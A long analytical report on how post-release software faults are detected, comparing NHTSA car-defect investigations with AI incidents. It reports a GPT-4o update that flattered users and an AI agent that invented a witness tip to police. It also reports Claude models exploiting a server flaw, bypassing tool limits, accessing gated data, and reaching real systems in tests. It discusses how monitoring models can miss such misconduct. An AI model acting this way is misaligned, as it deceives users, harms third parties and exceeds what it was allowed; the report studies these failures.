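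Showing that a failure has become very rare takes far more encounters. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 30,000 stopped school buses without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that they illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000. Another substantial software release during that period could make the earlier encounters less relevant, much as Tesla's later changes complicated the Autopilot query.

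The company and the regulator should also agree on what counts as failure before they see the results. Otherwise, Waymo could exclude passes caused by its remote staff, and a critic could include passes by cars still waiting for the update. The criterion should cover regressions too, such as the cars blocking more emergency vehicles.

They would also have to agree on how many violations are acceptable. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. As with Cruise's comparison, human drivers may be a low standard for judging a repair. On the January morning in Austin, for example, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

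## What complaint counts can and cannot show

Complaints led to both the fastest and the slowest repair in these investigations. Tesla's testers reported false braking in version 10.3 of FSD Beta, and the company began sending out a correction the next day. Honda owners complained for more than eight years before a software fix reached dealers. The table compares eight cases by who noticed the fault, what the company or NHTSA blamed, what the company changed and who checked the change.

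| Case | Who noticed | Cause given | Change | Who checked | First known sign to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | Owners | Radar and software misread road features | Dealers reprogrammed both | NHTSA began to, with no known result | Start unclear; free to all owners from August 2019 |
| Tesla FSD Beta 10.3 | Customers | Broken communication between two chips | Corrected software | Tesla | About one day |
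| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Owners | None, though the timing partly matched the removal of radar | Two updates with unpublished contents | Nobody in public; NHTSA cited falling complaints | Three to four months, if the updates worked |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | Owners | "Software programming issues", a phrase Honda later removed | Dealer update for some model years | Nobody yet in public | More than eight years |
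| Cruise | Cruise, through crash reports | Wrong predictions, imprecise sensing at close range, misjudged risks ahead | A series of updates | Cruise, whose data NHTSA accepted | At least 17 months to the last update |
| Zoox | Zoox, through crash reports | Overcaution near crosswalks, wrong predictions about riders behind | Two updates | Zoox, whose data NHTSA accepted | 197 days |
| Tesla Autopilot misuse | NHTSA, from crashes | Weak controls on driver attention | A five-part update | NHTSA, still open | About two years or more |
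| Waymo and school buses | Waymo, a TV station and a school district | A new prediction method clashed with an older rule | Corrected priorities | Bus cameras and NHTSA, still open | Eight weeks, but violations continued |

The complaints about version 10.3 all came from cars that had just installed it, so they pointed to the update as the cause. The complaints about Hondas, the Model 3 and the Model Y came from several model years over a long period, so outsiders could do little except count them.

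Counting repaired cars is much easier, though it can't show whether the repair works. By January 2026, 98.8% of the Teslas in the Autopilot recall (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### More complaints, but no alleged crashes

Complaints are not a good measure of danger. In the three largest files of owner complaints about braking that NHTSA has compiled since 2022, the cars with the most complaints per vehicle have no alleged crashes.

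| | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Honda Accord and CR-V | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the count | June 2026 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
| Cars covered | 695,000 | About 3,000,000 | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Complaints per 100,000 cars | 170 | 43 | 36 |
| Complaints alleging a crash | 0 | 31 | 3 |
| Alleged crashes per 100,000 cars | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
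| All known reports, including the company's | 25,900 | 2,876 (probable) | 475 |
| All known reports per 100,000 cars | 3,727 | 96 | 161 |

The Accord and CR-V rates are based on the figure of nearly three million vehicles in AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*.

Tesla owners complained to NHTSA about four times as often as Honda Accord and CR-V owners. About 2.4% of the Honda complaints alleged a crash, but none of the Tesla complaints did. At the Honda rate, about 28 Tesla complaints would have alleged one, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A better explanation is that the Honda complaints are about emergency braking, which NHTSA left out of its final definition of the Tesla problem.

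The two Honda investigations have almost the same rate of alleged crashes. But the Insight and Passport rate is based on only three complaints, so the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 per 100,000 cars.

Adding the companies' own records also changes how car models rank. Per car, the Accord and CR-V have slightly more complaints to NHTSA than the Insight and Passport, but fewer total reports when Honda's records are included.

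Differences in vehicle age probably don't explain the gap between Tesla and the Accord and CR-V, because cars in each group had been on the road for an average of roughly four or five years when NHTSA counted complaints. News coverage of Tesla's phantom braking could explain some of it. The systems also differ in how much they are used, since emergency braking is normally active on every trip, whereas cruise control can brake without cause only after the driver switches it on. A rate per mile of use would therefore be fairer than a rate per car, but nobody has published the mileage needed to calculate it.

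Complaint rates can be misleading for robotaxis, which have no private owners to complain. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the Cruise investigation, lists no owner complaints and ten crashes for a fleet of 1,194 cars. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists no owner complaints and four collisions for a fleet of 258. A ranking by complaints would make these the safest vehicles of all, despite the crashes.

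### No crashes in 25,900 reports

The lack of crashes in the Tesla case is much better evidence than the number of complaints. By the rule of three, at most about one reported event in 8,600 leads to a crash, assuming that the reports are independent and would have included any crash.

The reports are probably not independent, because some owners reported the problem many times. If the 3,547 unique vehicles that NHTSA counted account for all the reports, many reports came from the same drivers on the same roads. Someone who always keeps a foot near the accelerator might report ten harmless events, which would be weak evidence of what would happen to a less careful driver. Treating each car as a single observation gives a much weaker limit of about one car in 1,200.

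A crash could also be missing from the file. After a rear-end collision, the driver in front may blame the one behind and never mention phantom braking. Tesla's records have had gaps too. In its separate investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA wrote that Tesla had described "internal data and labeling limitations" that kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. The agency thought this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. If there were only a 50% chance of identifying a given phantom-braking crash from Tesla's records, the limit would double, from one in 8,600 to one in 4,300.

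On the other hand, drivers are more likely to report a crash than a scare, which makes the limit too high. This bias probably affects the limit more than the gaps in the records do, but we can't confirm that from the files.

### What a burst of complaints reveals

People are more likely to report a problem after hearing about it in the news, which researchers call stimulated reporting. The Honda case is an unusually clear example. NHTSA seems to number complaints in the order they arrive, so the numbers on its list of Accord and CR-V complaints show roughly when each one came in. Between February 2022, when NHTSA opened the case, and April 2024, when it upgraded it, the agency assigned about 2,000 complaint numbers every 12 days on average.

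| Block of 2,000 complaint numbers | Accord and CR-V braking complaints |
|---|---|
| Second block before the burst | 3 |
| Block just before the burst | 8 |
| The burst | 197 |
| Block just after the burst | 32 |
| Second block after the burst | 28 |
| Last block on the list, ending in April 2024 | 7 |

The cars can't have become 25 times worse in less than two weeks and then mostly recovered, so news of the investigation very likely caused the burst of complaints.

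Most of the 197 owners had probably experienced the braking before the news without reporting it to NHTSA, so the burst of complaints is still evidence of how much the agency had been missing.

When NHTSA opened the case, six of 278 complaints (2.2%) alleged a crash. Of the roughly 1,000 that arrived over the next two years, 25 (2.5%) did. That share should have fallen if publicity had attracted mainly trivial complaints. The comparison is rough, because six is a small number and NHTSA later added more model years, but it gives no sign that the later complaints were less serious.

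A sudden rise in complaints can't show that a fault has become more common, and a fall can't show that a company has repaired it. An analyst would need the date of each braking event as well as the date of the complaint. If owners who wrote in March 2022 described events spread evenly over several years, the fault was old. If most described events from the previous month, a recent software change would be a more likely cause.

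### Why no single multiplier works

The share of known reports that reaches the regulator varies widely between investigations, so a multiplier from one cannot reliably correct for under-reporting in another. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA had 1,182 of 25,900 known reports, about one in 22. It had about one in 4.5 for the Insight and Passport, and probably almost one in two for the Accord and CR-V. Multiplying the Accord and CR-V complaints by 22, the Tesla figure, would predict more than 28,000 reports, about ten times the probable total.

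The ratios differ partly because the companies' records differ. Owners can complain to Tesla through the car or its app, so the company may collect mild complaints that a Honda owner would never take to a dealer. NHTSA also counted each Honda vehicle once in its combined totals but told Tesla to count repeated reports separately. If the 3,547 unique vehicles cover the whole Tesla file, Tesla's rate falls from 3,727 known reports per 100,000 cars to about 510 affected cars per 100,000. That is still higher than either Honda figure, but the gap is much smaller.

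Even a single company can get different totals when it answers the same question more than once. In the investigation of Smart Summon, which drives a parked Tesla to its owner, NHTSA published the results of two searches Tesla ran on its records.

| Type of record | March 2025 search | November 2025 search |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints to Tesla | 76 | 61 |
| Field reports | 36 | 10 |
| Service visits | 41 | 14 |
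| Owner complaints to NHTSA | 4 | 4 |
| Property-damage claims | 93 reports on 47 cars | 49 reports on 35 cars |

A company might reasonably remove duplicates or irrelevant items on a second look, and the 93 damage reports clearly included repeats. But the number of field reports fell by almost three-quarters, so the count depended heavily on how Tesla searched and what it considered relevant. Only the number of complaints to NHTSA stayed the same. If a regulator receives a total without an explanation of how the company searched, it can't tell whether a low number reflects a small problem or a narrow search.

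### Methods from drug safety

Regulators who monitor medicines have similar problems. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, news coverage produces bursts of reports, and nobody knows exactly how many reactions go unreported. Drug-safety analysts have developed methods that would also work on car complaints.

Disproportionality analysis compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a given reaction with the share for all other drugs, so it doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug. Here is the same calculation for an invented car, Model A.

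| | False braking | Other complaints | Share about false braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| All other models | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |

Dividing 20% by 2% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10, meaning false braking makes up ten times as large a share of complaints about Model A as of complaints about other cars. The calculation doesn't use the number of cars on the road, and a general reluctance to complain doesn't affect the result if it reduces complaints about brakes and about, say, paint by the same proportion. Since NHTSA's complaints are public, an outsider could calculate the ratio without the manufacturer's help.

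The method is best used to flag models for investigation, because a ratio can be high without a defect. Suppose a news story prompts another 240 owners of Model A to report false braking. The share rises to 300 of 540, or 56%, and the ratio to about 28, although the cars haven't changed. An analyst could reduce this problem by using only complaints made before the story. A very reliable car can also have a high ratio simply because its owners have little else to complain about. And if every manufacturer's cars brake falsely, the ratio can be low despite a defect. If the share for other models were 10% instead of 2%, Model A's ratio before the news story would be only 2.

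Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates how many cases appear on none of the lists. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later takes a second catch. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

The Insight and Passport figures allow a real calculation. NHTSA had 106 complaints, Honda had 412 reports, and the combined total without duplicates was 475. The overlap is 106 + 412 − 475, or 43. Honda's records therefore contained 43 of NHTSA's 106 complaints, about 41%. If they contained the same share of all cases, the total is:

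106 × 412 ÷ 43 ≈ 1,016

By this estimate, about 540 cases were in neither file, more than in both files together.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the two files. NHTSA's combined total counts each vehicle once, so if either file included several reports about the same car, the real overlap was below 43 and the estimate should be higher. With an overlap of 30, the estimate would be about 1,460.

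The calculation also assumes that appearing in one file doesn't change the chance of appearing in the other. An angry owner may write to both Honda and NHTSA, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high if Honda searched its records months before NHTSA received its last complaints in January 2025, because those later complaints could not have matched anything in Honda's file.

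The same calculation for Tesla gives about 30,000 reports, only 16% more than the known total, which would suggest that Tesla and NHTSA together had found most of them. Neither estimate includes drivers who would never complain to anyone, because they can't appear in either file. To include them, investigators would have to search the cars' own data, as NHTSA asked Cruise to do.

### Audits of the defects office

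Better statistics would help only if the defects office could act on them in time. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2023) sampled the defects office's investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021, leaving out 2020 because new procedures began that year. Motor1 reported that 33 of the 35 investigations missed their deadlines of 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and a year for an engineering analysis. According to Insurance Journal (2023), 26 of the 27 from 2018 and 2019 were late. Seven of the eight from 2021 must therefore have been late too, so the new procedures had not solved the problem.

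The auditors also found that the office had not followed its procedures for evaluating risk in any of the eight investigations from 2021, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take*. Staff decide whether to investigate by judging the risk, so if their judgements are inconsistent, 300 complaints might lead to an investigation of one car but not another.

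The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General credited NHTSA's defects office with restructuring, modernising its data systems and improving its risk-based processes. But it also found that NHTSA was slow to post investigation documents on its public website, which makes it harder for outsiders to check its investigations.

NHTSA's current targets are longer than its old ones, so an investigation that would once have been late may now count as on time. All six preliminary evaluations below still missed the current eight-month target.

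| Preliminary evaluation | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Honda Insight and Passport | 10 months |
| Zoox | 11 months |
| Waymo and school buses | 13 months |
| Cruise | 20 months |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | 26 months |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 52 months |

Some of the delay is understandable, since phantom braking leaves no broken part to examine and the agency has to wait for companies to search their records. But delay is especially harmful with software, because after 52 months an investigator may be studying complaints about versions that no longer run on any car.

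The criticism is also old. Scovel (2014), in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, told a Senate subcommittee that the inspector general's office had already issued three audit reports since 2002 with recommendations on how NHTSA identifies defects. The next audit, which followed General Motors' recall of cars with faulty ignition switches, found weaknesses in data analysis, staffing and training, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). NHTSA had information linking the switches to fatal crashes as early as 2007, but the recall came only in 2014, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015). The case suggests that collecting more reports is not enough, because the agency had important evidence for years without recognising the defect.

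### Crashes that Tesla reported months late

Crash reports under the Standing General Order should be more complete than complaints, because companies have a legal duty to file them. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25-002, into whether Tesla was meeting that duty. NHTSA (2025) wrote that Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although it had to file most of them within one or five days of learning about the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

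The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the company learns of it. If a car's data never reached Tesla, the company might file a report six months after the crash and still meet the deadline. If the data was on Tesla's servers but no one had read it, it would be harder to argue that the company didn't know. NHTSA therefore began its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (25 September 2025) by asking when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, and attached a list of 123 reports.

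The agency also asked about failures in the systems that carry crash data from cars to the regulator, including database outages and faulty communication modules, and how Tesla would notice them. When a module or search tool breaks, the public sees no error, only fewer reports, which make the cars look safer.

In a revised letter of 10 October, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "NTSB", which the company had listed as ways it learned of crashes. Tesla receives data wirelessly from its cars, but it apparently found out about at least one crash because an employee mentioned it.

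In its September letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that was known from consumer claims and that Tesla had not reported. In October, it replaced that request with a question about how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits whose allegations Tesla's own data did not support. The September request would have been more useful for measuring under-reporting, because NHTSA could have matched crashes known from claims with crashes known from the cars' data and used capture-recapture to estimate how many were missing from both.

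In its October letter, NHTSA did ask about one specific omission, a crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed a drunk driver, according to the headline of the news story NHTSA cited. The agency also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data and whether any other source might still be incomplete.

Late reports can distort other investigations. When NHTSA opened its query into the Autopilot recall in April 2024, it counted 20 crashes in updated cars, mainly from reports filed under the order. The agency appears to number reports from all companies in one sequence. If so, the numbers suggest that Tesla filed about 86 of the 123 late reports after that count. Any that described earlier crashes in updated cars would have raised the total if Tesla had filed them in time.

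Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently, for much the same reasons as in the phantom-braking case. But researchers need to know how a company finds crashes to interpret the number it reports. NHTSA appears to have published no findings since, and the audit query was probably still open in early December 2026, more than 15 months after it began.

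## How faults in general-purpose AI have been noticed after release

Drivers know when their car has braked for nothing, but someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot often can't tell whether the system has a fault, because its answers vary anyway. When AI software acts on other people's websites, those people may not know that an AI was involved. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of how three such faults came to light.

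A fault can start in training, which sets a model's weights and so its general behaviour. It can start in the serving software, which runs the trained model on the company's computers and delivers its answers. Or it can start in the deployment setting, meaning the task, instructions and tools that someone gives the model. The right repair depends on where the fault started, since retraining a model won't help if a server is garbling its answers.

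| | GPT-4o flatters users | Claude's answers get worse | Claude sends police a false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | 24 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 18 July 2026 |
| Where the cause lay | Training | Serving software | Deployment setting, probably with a contribution from training |
| Who noticed | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | Users | Anthropic, in its logs |
| Time until the company recognised it | Three days | About three weeks to open an investigation | 72 days |
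| Time until a remedy was in place | Five days | 38 days | Up to 83 days for a temporary restriction |
| Who checked the remedy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the new version as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

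The problem came from how the model was trained. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

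A new signal can change which answer wins even if every other signal stays the same. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and there are two possible answers.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from users' thumbs | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if thumbs count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

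Training favours the candid answer at 20% but the flattering one at 40%, even though the main signal still ranks the flattering answer lower. As with a retuned braking threshold, no one can tell from the number alone which answers will change.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, given on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a broader explanation. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

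OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report training versions of the model with one change left out at a time, which could have shown how much each change mattered. Tesla's engineers had reproduced the false braking in FSD Beta 10.3 at will, but OpenAI had only a plausible combination of causes.

### Good test results and a feeling that something was off

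OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's skills and personality, and safety tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users had received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

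The company therefore had to decide whether to rely on good numbers or on the unease of a few experts. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this fault. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in such tests, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well whether or not its answers had improved. The Dutch test-track study of emergency braking was a similarly weak check on false braking.

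OpenAI missed the flattery because it wasn't measuring it, so more testing of the same kind would only have produced more good results. The flattery was common enough for a few people to sense it in ordinary conversations. In the driving cases, by contrast, false braking was usually missed because it was too rare to show up in a modest number of test miles.

Flattery also differs from phantom braking in that many people like being told they are right. The users whom a sycophantic model harms most may therefore be the ones who rate it highest. Customer satisfaction is some evidence that a car's brakes work, but it is much weaker evidence that a chatbot is honest.

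The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that some users objected to answers that felt inauthentic or ingratiating. OpenAI monitored feedback and its internal measures for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have made the service unstable.

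This case is the closest match to version 10.3. A new release changed the behaviour suddenly, many people encountered the change within days, and the company could return to an earlier version. OpenAI did not need to know the cause to roll back the release. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, whereas Tesla began sending out corrected software in less than two days.

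Tesla's testers had one advantage over ChatGPT's users because they knew they had just installed new software. OpenAI had expected its update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, so a user who noticed that ChatGPT's replies had become gushing that weekend had less reason to connect the change with a release.

OpenAI checked its own repair and reported that users again had a version with "more balanced responses", but it gave no measurement of sycophancy before the update, during it or after the rollback. Returning to the old model removed whatever the update had added, but not any sycophancy the old model already had, and the company's earlier discussions suggest that it had some.

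OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release approval process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and give direct feedback, much as Tesla did with FSD Beta. The volunteers would help only if OpenAI asked them about more than whether they liked the answers.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, to a good outage postmortem, the account that engineers write after a service fails. The second statement covers most of what a carmaker puts in a recall report. It also describes the doubts that people inside the company had before the release, which recall reports seldom include.

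### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, none of them in the model's training. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Sam McAllister dated the first fault to 5 August.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. It offers the model through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of hardware needs its own adjustments, but Claude's answers are supposed to be equally good on all three.

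The fault of 5 August sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, to servers set up for unusually long texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

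The other two faults disrupted how Claude chooses words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates the probability of every possible token, and the serving software picks one of the likelier ones. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, which put odd characters into answers and errors into code.

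The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. It interfered with the step that picks out the most probable tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the system therefore chose worse tokens more often than it should have. Anthropic did not give the share of requests affected by either of the word-choice faults.

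As with the communication fault between Tesla's chips, anyone who judged the system only by its output could have blamed the model. Some people suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save computing power. The company said it had never reduced quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

### Complaints that looked like ordinary grumbling

Anthropic wrote that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Chatbots give some bad answers even when they are working normally, and the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. A small fault therefore adds only slightly to the usual number of complaints.

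Suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of answers spoiled by a fault. These complaint rates are invented, but the shares of affected requests are the real figures for Sonnet 4.

| Share of requests affected | Overall complaint rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 16% | 4.9% |

A rise from 2.0% to 2.1% could easily come from a busy week or a critical post on social media, but a rise to 4.9% is hard to miss. This fits the timing of Anthropic's investigation, which began only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

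The faults also overlapped. One user might see a stray foreign character, another might get a weaker answer, and a third might notice nothing. An engineer who expected a single cause would have found these reports contradictory. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that users' reports at first looked like normal variation in performance.

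Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline either. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a single bad token in a long answer doesn't always make the final result wrong. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. Those rules protect users, but they made it harder to examine the answers people were complaining about.

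Chance variation in test scores makes small faults even harder to see. Suppose a test has 500 questions and Claude normally gets 80% of them right. Chance can move the score by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. A fault that affects 0.8% of answers and halves their accuracy would lower the average score by only 0.3 points. If the same fault affected 16% of answers, the score would drop by 6.4 points. Engineers would probably notice that, but only if they ran the test through the affected servers during the affected hours.

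On 12 September, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). Ten minutes later, it announced on its status page that it had found the causes and put a fix in place for each. It closed the incident and published its postmortem on 17 September. The Decoder reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

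The episode resembles the complaints about phantom braking in the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y more than those about version 10.3. Users had not all just installed the same release, and several changes overlapped. They formed a theory without inside information, much as drivers blamed the removal of radar. Anthropic found the causes within weeks, but the public still has no confirmed cause for the braking in those Teslas.

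One likely reason is that Anthropic ran much of the system itself. It could send the same prompt to two servers and compare the results, repeating this hundreds of times to average out the variation. Investigators can't make the same comparison with two Teslas, because two cars can't drive through the same shadow at the same moment. A company that serves a model centrally can also correct it without waiting for anyone to visit a dealer or install an update.

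Similar complaints returned in April 2026, when developers reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become inconsistent. Some guessed that the company had secretly switched them to a cheaper model. Anthropic published another postmortem, according to Trend Reader's *Anthropic's Claude Code Postmortem* (2026).

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model was already on sale, but this happened in one of Anthropic's own tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases.

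Claude filled in the police tip form as if it were a possible witness. It referred to someone "matching the description", although the page described no culprit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip until then, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". These dates put the delay closer to three months. Police officials also met company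 representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

The most direct cause was the deployment setting. Anthropic had connected the model to real websites and told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company thought clearer limits in its test tasks might have prevented some of the failures it had found.

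But a person given the same instructions would probably not have invented a witness statement. Anthropic recognised that vague tasks also come up every day in ordinary use, so better wording in its own tests can't fully solve the problem. It said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. As with version 10.3, there was more than one possible cause, and the company seems to have accepted both explanations.

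The police case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data meant to require a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

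The company attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This explains the case of the paywalled data better than the police tip, because nothing in the published account suggests that anything had blocked the model before it filled in the form.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, pointed out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate a rate, as in the Tesla case.

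### Finding a fault that nobody complained about

The police never saw the tip, so they could not have complained about it. Anthropic found it only because of a search it had begun for a different reason. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, which led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the internet and compromised real systems. It had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to look for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed some. Staff discovered this in August while collecting transcripts to share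 with METR, an independent AI evaluator. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

While preparing evidence for an outsider, the company found something its own search had missed. NHTSA can have a similar effect when it asks a carmaker how it searched its files.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

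Anthropic looked for serious incidents first and then broadened its review to milder ones, Rijo reported, and most of the cases in the October report came from the broader review. This order made sense because a break-in is more serious than a submitted form. It also helps explain why the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, even though Anthropic had started reviewing transcripts the same month the model sent it.

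Cruise and Zoox also found faults by searching their logs, but their search was easier because a program can pick out every moment when a car braked at more than 0.4 g. A program can't use a similar numerical threshold to separate a false witness statement from a harmless message in a contact form, so a person or a model has to read the transcript and judge it. Using Claude makes the search possible at this scale, but it may overlook the same kinds of misconduct that the tested model commits. People could measure that risk by reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude passed as harmless.

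Outsiders can sometimes provide an independent check. The operator of da.gd, a service that shortens web addresses, contacted Anthropic about how the site was being used. Austin's school-bus cameras provided a similar check on Waymo, but they recorded every vehicle that passed illegally, while a website's owner has to notice odd traffic and work out where it came from.

As an immediate remedy, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's temporary limits on where its cars could go, this restriction works even if no one understands why the model misbehaved. But it applies only to Anthropic's tests, not to customers who let Claude use the web.

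The company will keep the restriction until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tooling blocked every case in the October report, according to Rijo. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. They are also not a random sample, since they are the ones the company's searches could find. Even if the tooling had blocked 30 out of 30 randomly chosen cases, it could still miss up to one in ten by the rule of three.

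## Incident-reporting rules for general-purpose AI, tested against the driving cases

When Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip in October 2026, no law clearly required it to. The European Union, California and New York have adopted incident-reporting rules for general-purpose AI, but most apply only after serious harm. The driving cases are a useful test of these rules because several of the faults were found before anyone was hurt.

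### The European Union

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, which the Act mostly defines by their use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, a company that puts such a system on the market must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. The Act as adopted applies this duty from 2 August 2026.

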